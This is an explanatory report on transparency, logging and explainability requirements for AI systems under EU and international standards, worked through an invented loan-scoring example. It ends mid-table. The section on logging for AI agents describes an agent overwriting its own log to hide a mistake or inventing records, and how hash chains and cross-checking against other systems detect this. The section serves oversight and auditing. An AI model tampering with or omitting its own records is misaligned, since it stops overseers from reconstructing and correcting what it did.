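Meeting one duty does little to meet another. An applicant who reads "You are chatting with an AI system" does not learn how often the loan model is wrong. The instructions cover the model's limitations, but they are written for the bank. A viewer learns from a machine-readable mark only if a program checks for it and displays the result.

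VDE also quotes ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". This definition fits Article 13 badly. A firm could publish its code and data without explaining whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment, or keep both secret and still write instructions that every loan officer understands.

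### The European draft for Article 13

The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to spell out Article 13. According to StandICT, a European website on standards, its requirements and guidance apply to any sector, as do those in the part on human oversight. VDE says the standard is meant to help organisations build transparency into a system throughout its life cycle. In February 2026, ETUC reported that a single draft still covered transparency, logging and human oversight. JTC 21 later split that draft. Public descriptions are short because, as ETUC notes, standards in progress are confidential.

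CEN-CENELEC's draft of the logging part gives some idea of what to expect. It uses the Act's definition of instructions for use and ends with clauses on technical documentation and on those instructions. It also ties some requirements to the kind of harm that could occur, such as an additional requirement on how long providers must keep logs if the harm is irreversible. A similar approach to transparency would make "appropriate" more precise, for example by requiring error rates for separate groups wherever a system could discriminate. Whether prEN 18229-2 takes this approach is not public.

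In August 2026, DIN published a free alternative in Germany, the 78-page specification *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026). It groups its criteria into categories such as data, algorithm, process and actors. One criterion is whether the training, validation and test data are separate. This matters because a model tested on loans it has already seen will look more accurate than it is. The specification is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

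### Complete but unreadable

Suppose the software firm documents every item in the taxonomy, and the result runs to 900 pages. The error rate for tenants is on page 612. At two minutes a page, a loan officer would need 30 hours to read it all.

The firm has made the information available but has hardly communicated it, so the two ISO/IEC definitions would give different results. The document should fail under Article 13 because it is neither concise nor clear. Brännström and colleagues would find that the officer's question has an answer. They deliberately leave aside whether the reader can understand it, reasoning that good presentation doesn't help if the system can't supply a true answer. They agree that comprehension matters, so their test is best understood as a minimum.

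Article 13 is hard to satisfy because it requires information to be both complete and concise, and complete information takes more pages. One solution is to write in layers. *Signs for Ethical AI* (2020) proposed putting a few visual signs at the top, followed by a factsheet that lists each AI service with its purpose and the personal data it needs, and then full details of the data and code. A loan officer could stop at the factsheet, while an auditor could go on to the full details.

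With layers, the problem becomes choosing what goes on top. In that scheme, the signs for the whole system take the most restrictive value of any part, so one "subjective" service out of ten labels the whole system subjective. This is cautious, but many large systems would get the same sign. A firm could also keep the tenant figure in the bottom layer, where few officers would look.

A readable top layer also costs money. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022) grouped readers by technical background and argued that companies must invest significant time and resources to reach readers without one, such as teachers. A standard that asks only for "clear" instructions gives a firm little reason to spend that money. A committee could replace "clear" with a test on readers, such as requiring that 18 out of 20 loan officers find the tenant figure within five minutes.

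### Whether disclosure produces accountability

ISO/IEC list better accountability among the aims of 12792, and VDE says that transparency promotes it. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. By disclosing, the firm commits itself to statements about its system, such as an error rate of 20%.
2. Somebody compares these statements with what the system does, or with what the law requires.
3. If there is a mismatch, that person can demand a correction or impose a penalty.
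4. The firm expects this and takes more care from the start.

Critics mostly object to the third step. A tenant may learn that the system wrongly refuses 35% of creditworthy tenants, but if this is the only bank in town and it offers no review, the tenant cannot act on the figure. The bank can then claim that it warned everyone. Brännström and colleagues call disclosures that serve no particular purpose "tokenistic", and they cite Ananny and Crawford's argument that transparency has to specify an audience and a question.

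Defenders can answer that people other than the person harmed can act on the information. The bank can change supplier, a regulator can investigate, and a journalist can compare lenders. A shared taxonomy helps all of them because suppliers are easier to compare when they report the same item under the same name. But the information has to reach people who can do these things, and a notice on an applicant's screen may not reach them.

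Brännström and colleagues also take a legal argument from the scholar Margot Kaminski. People need to see errors to use a right to correction, and which factors counted to use a right against discrimination. Without that information, the rights are effectively void. Disclosure is not enough by itself even on this argument, but the argument is a good reason not to abolish disclosure just because it sometimes achieves nothing.

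Preparing a disclosure can change the firm's behaviour even if nobody reads it. To report an error rate for tenants, the firm has to separate their test results from everyone else's, perhaps for the first time, and its engineers may then fix any problem this reveals before the product ships. This works only if the firm has to report the figure, but ISO/IEC 12792 lets it leave the figure out.

The objection is therefore strong against some disclosures and weak against others. Under Article 13, the recipient is a business that can renegotiate its contract or stop using the system. Under Article 50, someone who learns that they are talking to a chatbot gains little unless they can also reach a person. The loan system's notice to applicants has a similar limit. If the bank abolished reviews by loan officers, the sentence about tenants would warn applicants of something they could do nothing about,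 though a regulator with the same figure could still investigate.

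## Logging as a record of what the system did

An event log is the record a system keeps of specified events during its operation. A regulator investigating the loan system's treatment of tenants may want to know what happened to one application last March, including what income the system received for that applicant and which officer reviewed the refusal. The regulator needs the event log for this, because the instructions for use give the model's average error rate but not these details.

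The standards committees treat logging separately from disclosure because a firm writes a disclosure for readers whose questions it can guess, while software writes a log before anyone has asked a question, and most entries will never be read. BSI's *AI system logging*, the original proposal for a European standard, mentions a discussion with Commission observers about whether systems should send log data to authorities in real time. The observers leaned towards a "blackbox" approach, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, where the data stay in storage until somebody needs them.

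### What Article 12 requires

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the AI Act requires automatic logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor it in use. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

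Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. For the loan system, Article 12 specifies no fields, not even the model version.

The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that this minimum is a twentieth of the time the provider must keep the system's documentation. Six months is short for lending, because many borrowers who default do so later than that. Under a special rule set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. But if the software firm runs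 the system on its own servers and holds the only copy of the logs, it might delete them after six months unless the contract requires it to keep them longer.

An authority can get access to the logs by making a reasoned request. Article 12 gives the applicant no right to see them.

### Choosing events from risks

JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18229-1 (May 2026) defines an event as a change of states or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that fails to occur also counts. The note is useful because software tends to log only what happens. If no officer opens an alert, the designer must have set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, for the system to record that it passed without a response.

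The AI Act uses "traceability" without defining it. JTC 21 defines it for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs that meet this definition could still be of little help in judging whether a particular refusal was right.

The draft has a separate clause for each purpose of logging, with a further clause on hazardous situations. The last column below is invented.

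| Purpose | What somebody wants to find out | Event the loan system might log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing hazardous situations | Could the system be harming people? | Refusals in one district rise from 40% to 60% |
| Detecting substantial modifications | Is this still the system that the firm assessed? | Somebody raises the loan limit from €20,000 to €200,000 |
| Monitoring after sale | Does it work as well as it did in tests? | An officer reverses a refusal |
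| Helping the deployer watch operation | Does anything need attention now? | Approvals stay above 80% for five minutes |

"Harm" here means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. Discriminatory loan refusals are therefore a harm, but the money a bank loses when a fault approves hundreds of bad loans is not in itself. A bank that wants to investigate such losses may have to log more than the clauses on hazardous situations require.

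The firm starts with its risk analysis when choosing which events to log. Suppose it has identified a risk that the model consistently refuses good applicants from one district. It would then have to decide which events to detect (refusals, reviews and reversals), which of them are relevant to that risk, and how much of each to record. In this case, it would have to record each applicant's district, even if the model never uses it.

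The draft also has a clause on "continual reassessment of events to log". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international logging standard 24970, explains that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But reassessment doesn't fill in earlier records, so if the firm adds the district to the log in June, nobody can use the log to compare January's refusals by district.

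JTC 21's extra rule for irreversible harm would require the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This works for a medical system whose patients eventually show symptoms, but is much harder to apply to a wrongly refused loan, which may never be discovered.

### The international document behind the European one

JTC 21 lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the standard's content counts as part of the European requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international committee supplies the technical foundations and the European committee connects them to the law.

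According to ISO/IEC, a log entry typically contains a time, a source, an event type, the data and sometimes a severity level. A system can make an entry during normal operation, when automated monitoring finds something such as model drift, or when a person intervenes. ISO/IEC also adopt TS 8200's terms for controllers, control points and handovers, which the firm can use to record who had control and when.

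The information model, which shows how these data fit together, appears only as an example in an annex. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft, confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema, although the original European proposal included machine-readable ones. One bank can therefore log an intervention as "override" and another as "manual change", and an auditor has to translate the terms before comparing the logs. The committee could have fixed the names of a few events that nearly every system has, such as an error or a human intervention, and left the rest open, since a street camera and a loan system record very different things.

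ISO/IEC are stricter about documentation. The provider has to explain and justify how it chose which events to log, and specify what happens if logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. In that case, the loan system could stop lending or carry on without a record. Stopping protects the evidence, but it lets an attacker halt the bank's lending by flooding the log.

### A log of one decision

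The log below is invented. It follows one application from the form to the payment.

| No. | Time | Source | Event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 March, 10:14:07 | Web form | Application received | No. 48213: income €2,400 a month, debts €9,000, loan €12,000 |
| 2 | 2 March, 10:14:08 | Model, version 4.2 | Score calculated | 54 |
| 3 | 2 March, 10:14:08 | Decision software | Application declined | Score below cut-off of 60 |
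| 4 | 2 March, 10:14:09 | Message service | Notice sent | Refusal, with right to a review |
| 5 | 4 March, 09:31:40 | Web form | Review requested | Two payslips attached |
| 6 | 4 March, 15:02:11 | Officer 17 | File opened | |
| 7 | 4 March, 15:09:52 | Officer 17 | Refusal reversed | "Payslips show €2,900" |
| 8 | 4 March, 15:10:03 | Payment system | Payment sent | €12,000 |

An investigator can use this log to establish that version 4.2 of the model produced the score, that the model was given an income figure of €2,400, and that officer 17 reversed the refusal after spending 7 minutes and 41 seconds with the file. The log is also evidence that the mistake came from the form, where the income was €500 too low.

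The log doesn't show whether the system would have approved the loan with the right income. If the firm has kept version 4.2, it can find out by running the application again with €2,900. Without the version number in entry 2, nobody would know which model to run.

Entries 1 and 2 record the model's input and output. The log can't show why the model weighed income as it did, because its weights were set in training that finished long before the application arrived. Finding the reasons for the score requires explainability methods.

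The regulator's question about tenants also remains unanswered, because no log entry records whether the applicant rents. The model doesn't use that fact, so an engineer who logs only inputs and outputs would leave it out.

The log also doesn't show what the officer understood. The file was open for nearly eight minutes, which is long enough for a careful check, but the officer may have been doing something else. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confused roles and poor oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, when oversight happens and who is responsible for the final decision. The log above includes some of this, but it doesn't show whether officer 17 was allowed to approve €12,000 alone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*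 (2026) similarly concludes that a record can satisfy the logging duty and still fail to support human oversight.

Logs for a system like this need little storage. At eight entries per application and 500 bytes per entry, a million applications take up about 4 gigabytes. The greater concern is privacy, because the logs would contain the incomes and debts of a million people. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft calls for long-term storage only of logs that the organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The bank could also remove names and application numbers from older entries, which would still let it compare districts but not look up what happened to application 48213.

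### Agents that take thousands of steps

An AI agent produces a much longer record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) estimates that an agent processing a loan application with several documents might make hundreds of calls to other software. The record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and most of it is irrelevant to any given failure.

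*ClawTrace* (2026) describes a logger for OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The logger records when each session, tool call and sub-agent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work) starts and ends, as well as the language model's inputs and outputs. It also links each sub-agent to the call that created it, so an investigator can trace a bad payment back to the agent that ordered the work.

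*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the agent's reasoning too, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. This can help engineers find where a task went wrong, though the written reasoning may not match what produced the action. External actions, such as payments and emails, deserve priority because they affect people directly and someone else can often confirm them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That inventory would also be a good first draft of the list of events to log.

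Even a complete list of actions can lack the context that makes it useful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. The problem is worse when several agents share a task, because no single log then captures the complete decision, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns. If one agent at a bank checks payslips, another calculates the score and a third makes the payment, all three logs need at least a common case number.

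Writing the entries takes little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder, sets a goal of less than a millisecond per event, or under five seconds for a task of 5,000 steps. Reading them is more expensive, especially if another model has to do it. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) reports experiments in which giving a model the full history cost $7.49 per run. A cheaper method of supplying the same history cost about $1.06, but the model then failed all ten runs. A condensed history, which software updated by fixed rules, showed no loss of accuracy at about a quarter of the cost of a comparable full-history method, though the samples were small. The bank could give its officers such a summary every day, but it should also keep the full log, because the summary may leave out a detail that a later investigation needs.

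### When the system can write to its own log

Most agents keep their log in a simple file, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite it. An agent with write access could do the same to hide a mistake. The paper proposes letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, or that at least reveals tampering.

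A common way to reveal tampering is a hash chain, which links the entries by digital fingerprints. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the function that calculates fingerprints, then each fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes "Officer 17" to "Officer 12" in entry 7 of the loan log, h₇ no longer matches, and neither does h₈. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate both. The chain therefore protects the log only if another party, such as an auditor, holds a recent fingerprint. If the bank sends one every hour, whoever controls the file has up to an hour to alter an entry undetected.

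A hash chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent never logs a payment, all the fingerprints still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, addresses omissions in logs by comparing records from different systems. In a hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires approval through an authorisation server for each email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail system confirms delivery, but the server has no record of approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim, even though the agent's own log showed no problem. For another email, the server's log for that hour is missing, so Zhao calls the case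 "undecidable" instead of assuming that the firm's claim holds.

The bank could check its agent in the same way, by comparing the agent's log with the payment system's records. If a payment appears only in the payment system, the agent failed to log it. If it appears only in the agent's log, the payment may have failed, or the agent may have made it up. This works because money can't leave the bank without passing through the payment system. But there may be no second record when the agent reads a customer's file that it has no reason to open, unless the bank makes the agent fetch files through software that keeps its own log and that the agent can't modify.

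## Scoring how transparent a system or company is

A bank choosing between two loan systems might want to compare how much each supplier discloses, including whether its logs would be good enough for an investigation. The ISO/IEC taxonomy doesn't help much because it sets no minimum or scale. Two other schemes produce numbers. IEEE standard 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), grades a single system. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scores the companies that build large AI models.

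### Five groups and six levels

IEEE 7001 covers systems that can make decisions by themselves, and its drafters had loan recommendation software in mind as well as robots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the design in *IEEE P7001*. The drafters define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. They treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, whereas ISO/IEC treat it as a separate property.

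The standard gives a system a separate grade for each of five groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level is a requirement, and the tester only has to decide whether the system demonstrably meets it. Users and accident investigators have the levels set out in the tables below. For the other three groups, the worked examples from Winfield and colleagues include these demands:

- *General public*: the system identifies itself as a machine (level 1), and people can find out what data it stores and why (level 2).
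- *Safety certifiers*: the developer supplies a description of the system and of how it validated it (level 2), then a simulation of the system (level 3). Higher levels may require source code.
- *Lawyers and expert witnesses*: the company has certified quality management (level 1), an ethical risk assessment (level 2), a process of ethical governance (level 3) and complete audit trails for all of these (level 4).

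The drafters deliberately set most levels above ordinary practice. A well-designed product should already meet level 1, while some higher levels depended on research that was unfinished in 2021. A company uses a risk assessment to help choose its target level for each group, so a robot vacuum cleaner may not need to answer questions about its behaviour.

### Grading the loan system

In the standard's own credit-scoring example, the loan applicants are the users and levels 1 to 3 are recommended. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the wording of the user levels. The bank's notice to applicants names the inputs and offers a review, but gives no reason for a refusal.

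| Level for users | Requirement | Does the loan system meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation | No. The notice lists the inputs but describes no scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material | No |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | No. The refusal arrives at once, but without a reason |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | No |
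| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | No |

The grade is 0, but the bank could raise it with little effort. Two worked examples of approved and declined applications would probably reach level 1. A sentence such as "repayments would take 48% of your income, and the limit is 40%" would meet level 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so the bank could add that sentence and skip the training material.

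The levels for investigators are cumulative. Winfield and colleagues give a short version written for robots, so to grade the loan system we read "sensor inputs" as entries on the form and "actuator outputs" as notices and payments. The evidence for the grade is the eight-entry log of application 48213.

| Level for investigators | Requirement | Does the loan system meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
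| 1 | A recording that allows playback of the events around an accident | Yes |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of inputs, user commands and outputs | Yes |
| 3 | As level 2, in line with an open or industry standard, and with high-level decisions | No. The log records decisions, but in the firm's own format |
| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions | No. The log gives the cut-off, but not why the score was 54 |
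| 5 | As level 4, with tools for visualising the log | No |

The grade is 2, and it would stay at 2 if the firm supplied excellent visualisation tools but kept its own log format.

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The loan system therefore complies, even though it scores 0 for applicants. Winfield and colleagues warn that a statement of compliance alone would be misleading, and say a supplier should report the grade for every group. A bank that is told only that a system is "compliant with IEEE 7001" should ask for all five grades.

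### Revision and use

The 2021 edition of the standard was still current in August 2026, and anyone can read it for free (IEEE, 2022). A newer project, P8000.1, is developing a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, with indicators from the IEEE Standards Association for transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*, the group approved a first draft in April 2026.

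There is little public evidence that companies use IEEE 7001. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate it on two invented products, a talking teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner. Schor and colleagues tested the standard's user levels with designers, developers and managers who might have to apply them. They surveyed 40 people in late 2021, using a draft that hardly differed from the final text, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one level and one of the standard's examples, and only four found the level appropriate without conditions.

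One engineer could not tell whether a product had provided "accessible information", because the wording doesn't specify what users need to know. This is a serious problem for a standard promoted as having testable levels. The order of the levels also looked doubtful. Each level is typically supposed to be harder than the one before, but half of the respondents rated level 2 difficult to provide, compared with little more than a third for levels 3 and 4.

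Interviewees were most critical of the levels in the loan example. A product manager in finance objected that refused applicants need to know what they can do next, but level 1 doesn't require telling them. The bank's notice offers a review by an officer as a next step but gets no credit for it. The interviewees were a small, mostly European group who had not built anything to the standard, and nobody asked loan applicants. Still, their opinions suggest a grade could reward features that applicants would not have chosen.

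*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) rejects the division into groups because the boundaries between them are unclear. For example, the standard treats applicants as the users of a loan system, but the loan officer also uses the system every day and needs different information.

### One hundred questions for a company

A foundation model is a large model on which other products are built, such as the language model behind the bank's loan chatbot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, about a company and its flagship model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide them into three domains:

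- *Upstream* (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as its data, computing power, energy and cost.
- *Model* (30 indicators) covers the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- *Downstream* (36 indicators) covers use, including the number of users, prohibited uses and the reporting of incidents.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed for 13 indicators per company.

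Two team members then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who each awarded points at random to 31% of the items, roughly the average score before companies responded, would agree about 57% of the time. The scorers closed about three-quarters of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement, which is good for judgements of this kind.

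Each company could dispute its scores, and many sent corrections or new information. This raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Who wrote the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 of the original 100 unchanged | Seven companies, and the team for six |

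Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM). On average, companies met 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, but 75% of those on safeguards for people who build on the model. The scores are for flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and the companies' practices may have changed since.

### What a high score means

The index measures how much a company discloses. A company that published a detailed evaluation showing that its model was dangerous would earn the same points as one whose equally detailed evaluation showed a safe model. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the index for relying on high-level questions and calls for more quantifiable metrics.

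The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into the assessment. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the scoring team scored considerably higher. A few weeks of correspondence added about 10 points on average, so a five-point gap between two companies may only reflect how thoroughly each replied to the team.

The designers see the effort as part of the purpose, because they want companies to disclose more. Some evidence suggests that the index achieves this. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 companies submitted reports and released new information on about 17 indicators each. In 2025, eight of 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time because of the index. But participation is voluntary, and half as many companies wrote reports in 2025 as in 2024.

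### Two weightings, two winners

Every indicator is worth one point. A company earns a point for publishing a list of changes to its model, which all 13 did. It also earns one point for disclosing how much its training data overlap with the model's test questions, which none did adequately. Disclosing this overlap matters far more to a buyer, because overlap can inflate the test results. The number of indicators on a subject also acts as a hidden weight. Data acquisition has 12 indicators, so it counts 12 times as much as the overlap.

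Different weights can change which company scores higher. The table uses the 2025 results for Anthropic and DeepSeek on eight topics. The index team wrote both reports, so neither company had the advantage of preparing its own.

| | Points available | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building the model: data acquisition, data properties, computing power, model information | 30 | 4 | 10 |
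| Risks and use: risks, safeguards in the model, usage data, monitoring after release | 22 | 14 | 2 |
| Total if every item counts once | 52 | **18** | 12 |
| Total if building items count three times | 112 | 26 | **32** |

Anthropic scores higher than DeepSeek under equal weights, which a bank choosing a model for its chatbot might accept, and also if the bank gives more weight to risks and monitoring. The two companies tie if the building items count double. A university group studying how companies build models could reasonably triple the weight of those items, which would put DeepSeek ahead.

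The designers publish results for each topic, so readers can apply their own weights, as in this table. Equal weights are also easy to understand and harder to adjust in favour of one company. But most people will see only the total. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that no single standard can serve every user, and that pursuing one may favour the most powerful group while giving the impression that transparency has been achieved. IEEE 7001 avoids part of this problem by not combining its five grades into a total.

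Some rankings hold under almost any weighting of the indicators, which makes them much safer to rely on than comparisons of total scores. Anthropic met every indicator that OpenAI met except two, a reward programme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting user data. It also met others that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators outweighed all the ones that Anthropic alone met.

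### Statements that nobody has checked

The scorers decide whether a company's statement answers the question, without inspecting its servers, contracts or accounts. IBM, for example, earned a point for estimating that its model cost $10 million, made up of $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for three kinds of training work. Outsiders can check that these figures add up but can't confirm that IBM spent the money, so a company that invented plausible figures could earn the same point.

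A company can earn a point for energy use without disclosing the amount. If it rents computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can say so and name the cloud provider that does know. The designers introduced this rule because a developer can't disclose information it doesn't have. A regulator can use the answer to see whom to ask next, but a reader who sees the point may assume that the energy use is public.

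The designers have tightened the scoring rules for claims that outsiders could check. A company now gets credit for a reproducible evaluation only if it publishes the code and the prompts (the exact instructions given to the model). Only two of the 13 companies published both for their capability tests. Outsiders can't check a company's claim about how much it pays its data workers in a similar way unless they can see the payroll.

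IEEE 7001 requires information to be honest, which rules out both false and deceptive statements. But a tester can check that a "why" button exists much more easily than they can check that its answers are true. If the tester checked only for the button, the loan system could reach level 3 by giving every refused applicant the same wrong reason.

### Comparing one year with the next

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). That conclusion is only partly justified, because the test became harder and the mix of companies changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to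 have.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Comparing individual disclosures like these is more reliable than comparing averages.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced that its indicators would change as the technology and the policy questions changed. There is a good case for this, since a fixed list from 2023 would miss subjects such as AI agents and would go on rewarding empty answers. Scoring a few of the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators could still make the editions comparable. The nine unchanged indicators are too few for this purpose, because a single changed answer would move a company's score by 11 percentage points.

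## Explainability as comprehension of reasons

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), the specification on explainability, defines a system as explainable if a given audience can comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. This definition departs from the 2022 vocabulary. A transparency score can record that a lender gives refused applicants a reason, but it doesn't measure whether they understand it. The specification describes explainability methods and gives guidance on when to use each.

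### What counts as a reason

A reason can be a rationale, which the system relied on, or a justification, which need only be sufficient grounds for the decision. Suppose the loan model has learned to mark down incomes of exactly €2,000, because past borrowers who invented an income often chose a round figure and then failed to repay. An applicant who really does earn €2,000, and owes €9,000, receives a refusal. The bank could truthfully give either of these reasons:

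- *Rationale*: "The system gave you a low score because you entered an income of exactly €2,000."
- *Justification*: "On your income, debts of €9,000 are high enough to refuse this loan."

An applicant who hears the justification may spend a year paying off debts, apply again and get the same refusal, while one who hears the rationale can send in a payslip. The firm's engineers also need the rationale, because it exposes a bad rule. A justification is more useful to the loan officer who reviews the case, because an officer who upholds the refusal needs good grounds for it, whatever the model relied on. ISO/IEC list being able to justify one's own actions as a common aim of people who use AI.

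An explanation is a reason expressed in a way humans can understand. An interpretation is what a person understands. The sentence in the bank's letter is an explanation, and the applicant's conclusion, "I should enter €2,010 next time", is an interpretation. An analyst who plots thousands of scores against income and notices a dip at €2,000 has reached an interpretation without receiving an explanation. Explainability, by definition, depends on comprehension, so a lender can't establish it by checking its letters alone.

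Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model generally decides. ISO/IEC give the example of a judge with a system that estimates the risk of releasing defendants on bail. A global explanation is more useful when the judge is deciding whether to use the system for upcoming cases, and a local one is more useful when the judge is deciding how far to rely on a particular defendant's score.

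The two senses of "black box", closed and opaque, need different remedies. The supplier can open a closed box by publishing the model. If the model is opaque, more disclosure won't help, and somebody has to analyse or replace it. A buyer who complains of a "black box" should therefore specify which problem the supplier has to solve.

### Matching an explanation to its reader

TS 6254 classifies what a reader needs under seven headings, taken here from the ISO/IEC contents list. The entries for the two readers below are invented.

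| Heading | Refused applicant | Engineer at the software firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise of the audience | No training in statistics | Trained in machine learning |
| Activity that the explanation is for | Deciding whether to ask for a review | Looking for a fault |
| Scope | One refusal | All refusals in a month |
| Completeness | The two main factors | Every factor the model uses |
| Depth | "Your debts lowered your score" | How the model combines debts with income |
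| Reasoning path | From the refusal back to a figure the applicant can change | From the inputs, step by step, to the score |
| Implicit or explicit | A written sentence | Charts from which to draw conclusions |

Filling in such a table before choosing a method would prevent the common mistake of giving applicants whatever the engineers already have. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible if it means leaving out detail, but a bank could also use it to excuse giving a convenient reason that had little to do with the refusal.

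The specification lists six forms of explanation. A bank could give the applicant a number, a chart, a sentence, a structured list of rules, an example of a similar applicant it approved, or an interactive tool for trying out different debts and loan sizes. The interactive tool would probably be the most useful to an honest applicant, but it would also help a dishonest one work out what income to claim falsely.

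### Four technical approaches

The specification groups methods by where the understanding comes from. Again, the applications to the loan system are invented.

*Empirical analysis* means studying how the system performs on chosen data. ISO/IEC list error analysis, ablation and datasets built for analysis among these methods. In an ablation, the firm would remove one input, such as debts, and measure how much the decisions change. To check for the fault with round incomes, it could build a dataset of paired applications that are identical except that one states an income of €2,000 and the other €2,010. A 15-point difference between their scores would suggest that the fault is present.

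*Post hoc methods* analyse a model after training. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME as a common example. LIME explains one decision by submitting many slightly altered inputs and fitting a simple model to the outputs. A partial dependence plot gives a global view, showing how the predicted score changes as one feature changes. Many post hoc methods need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so an outside auditor can often use them without seeing inside the model.

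*Inherently interpretable components* hold their decision criteria in a form people can read, such as a points table or a small decision tree. Nobody has to build a separate explanation for them, though an applicant may still need help reading them.

*Architecture- and task-driven methods* build the explanation into the way the system works. With "multi-step processing", the loan system might first calculate the share of income that repayments would take and then compare it with a limit, so that an officer can check each step. With "rationale-based processing", the system presumably decides from a stated rationale. With "rationale generation as auxiliary output", it presumably produces the rationale alongside its decision, so the rationale need not be what led to the decision.

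### Calculating a Shapley value

One popular post hoc method, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs with a formula from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation among players in a game. As Phillips and colleagues explain, SHAP treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature that has not yet "joined" the game takes a default value.

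Suppose an applicant with an income of €3,000 a month and debts of €9,000 asks for a large loan, for which the bank requires a score of 72 instead of the usual 60. The model gives a score of 65, so the bank refuses. The firm uses a typical applicant's income of €2,200 and debts of €4,000 as defaults and keeps the loan size fixed. It then runs the model four times.

| Income | Debts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
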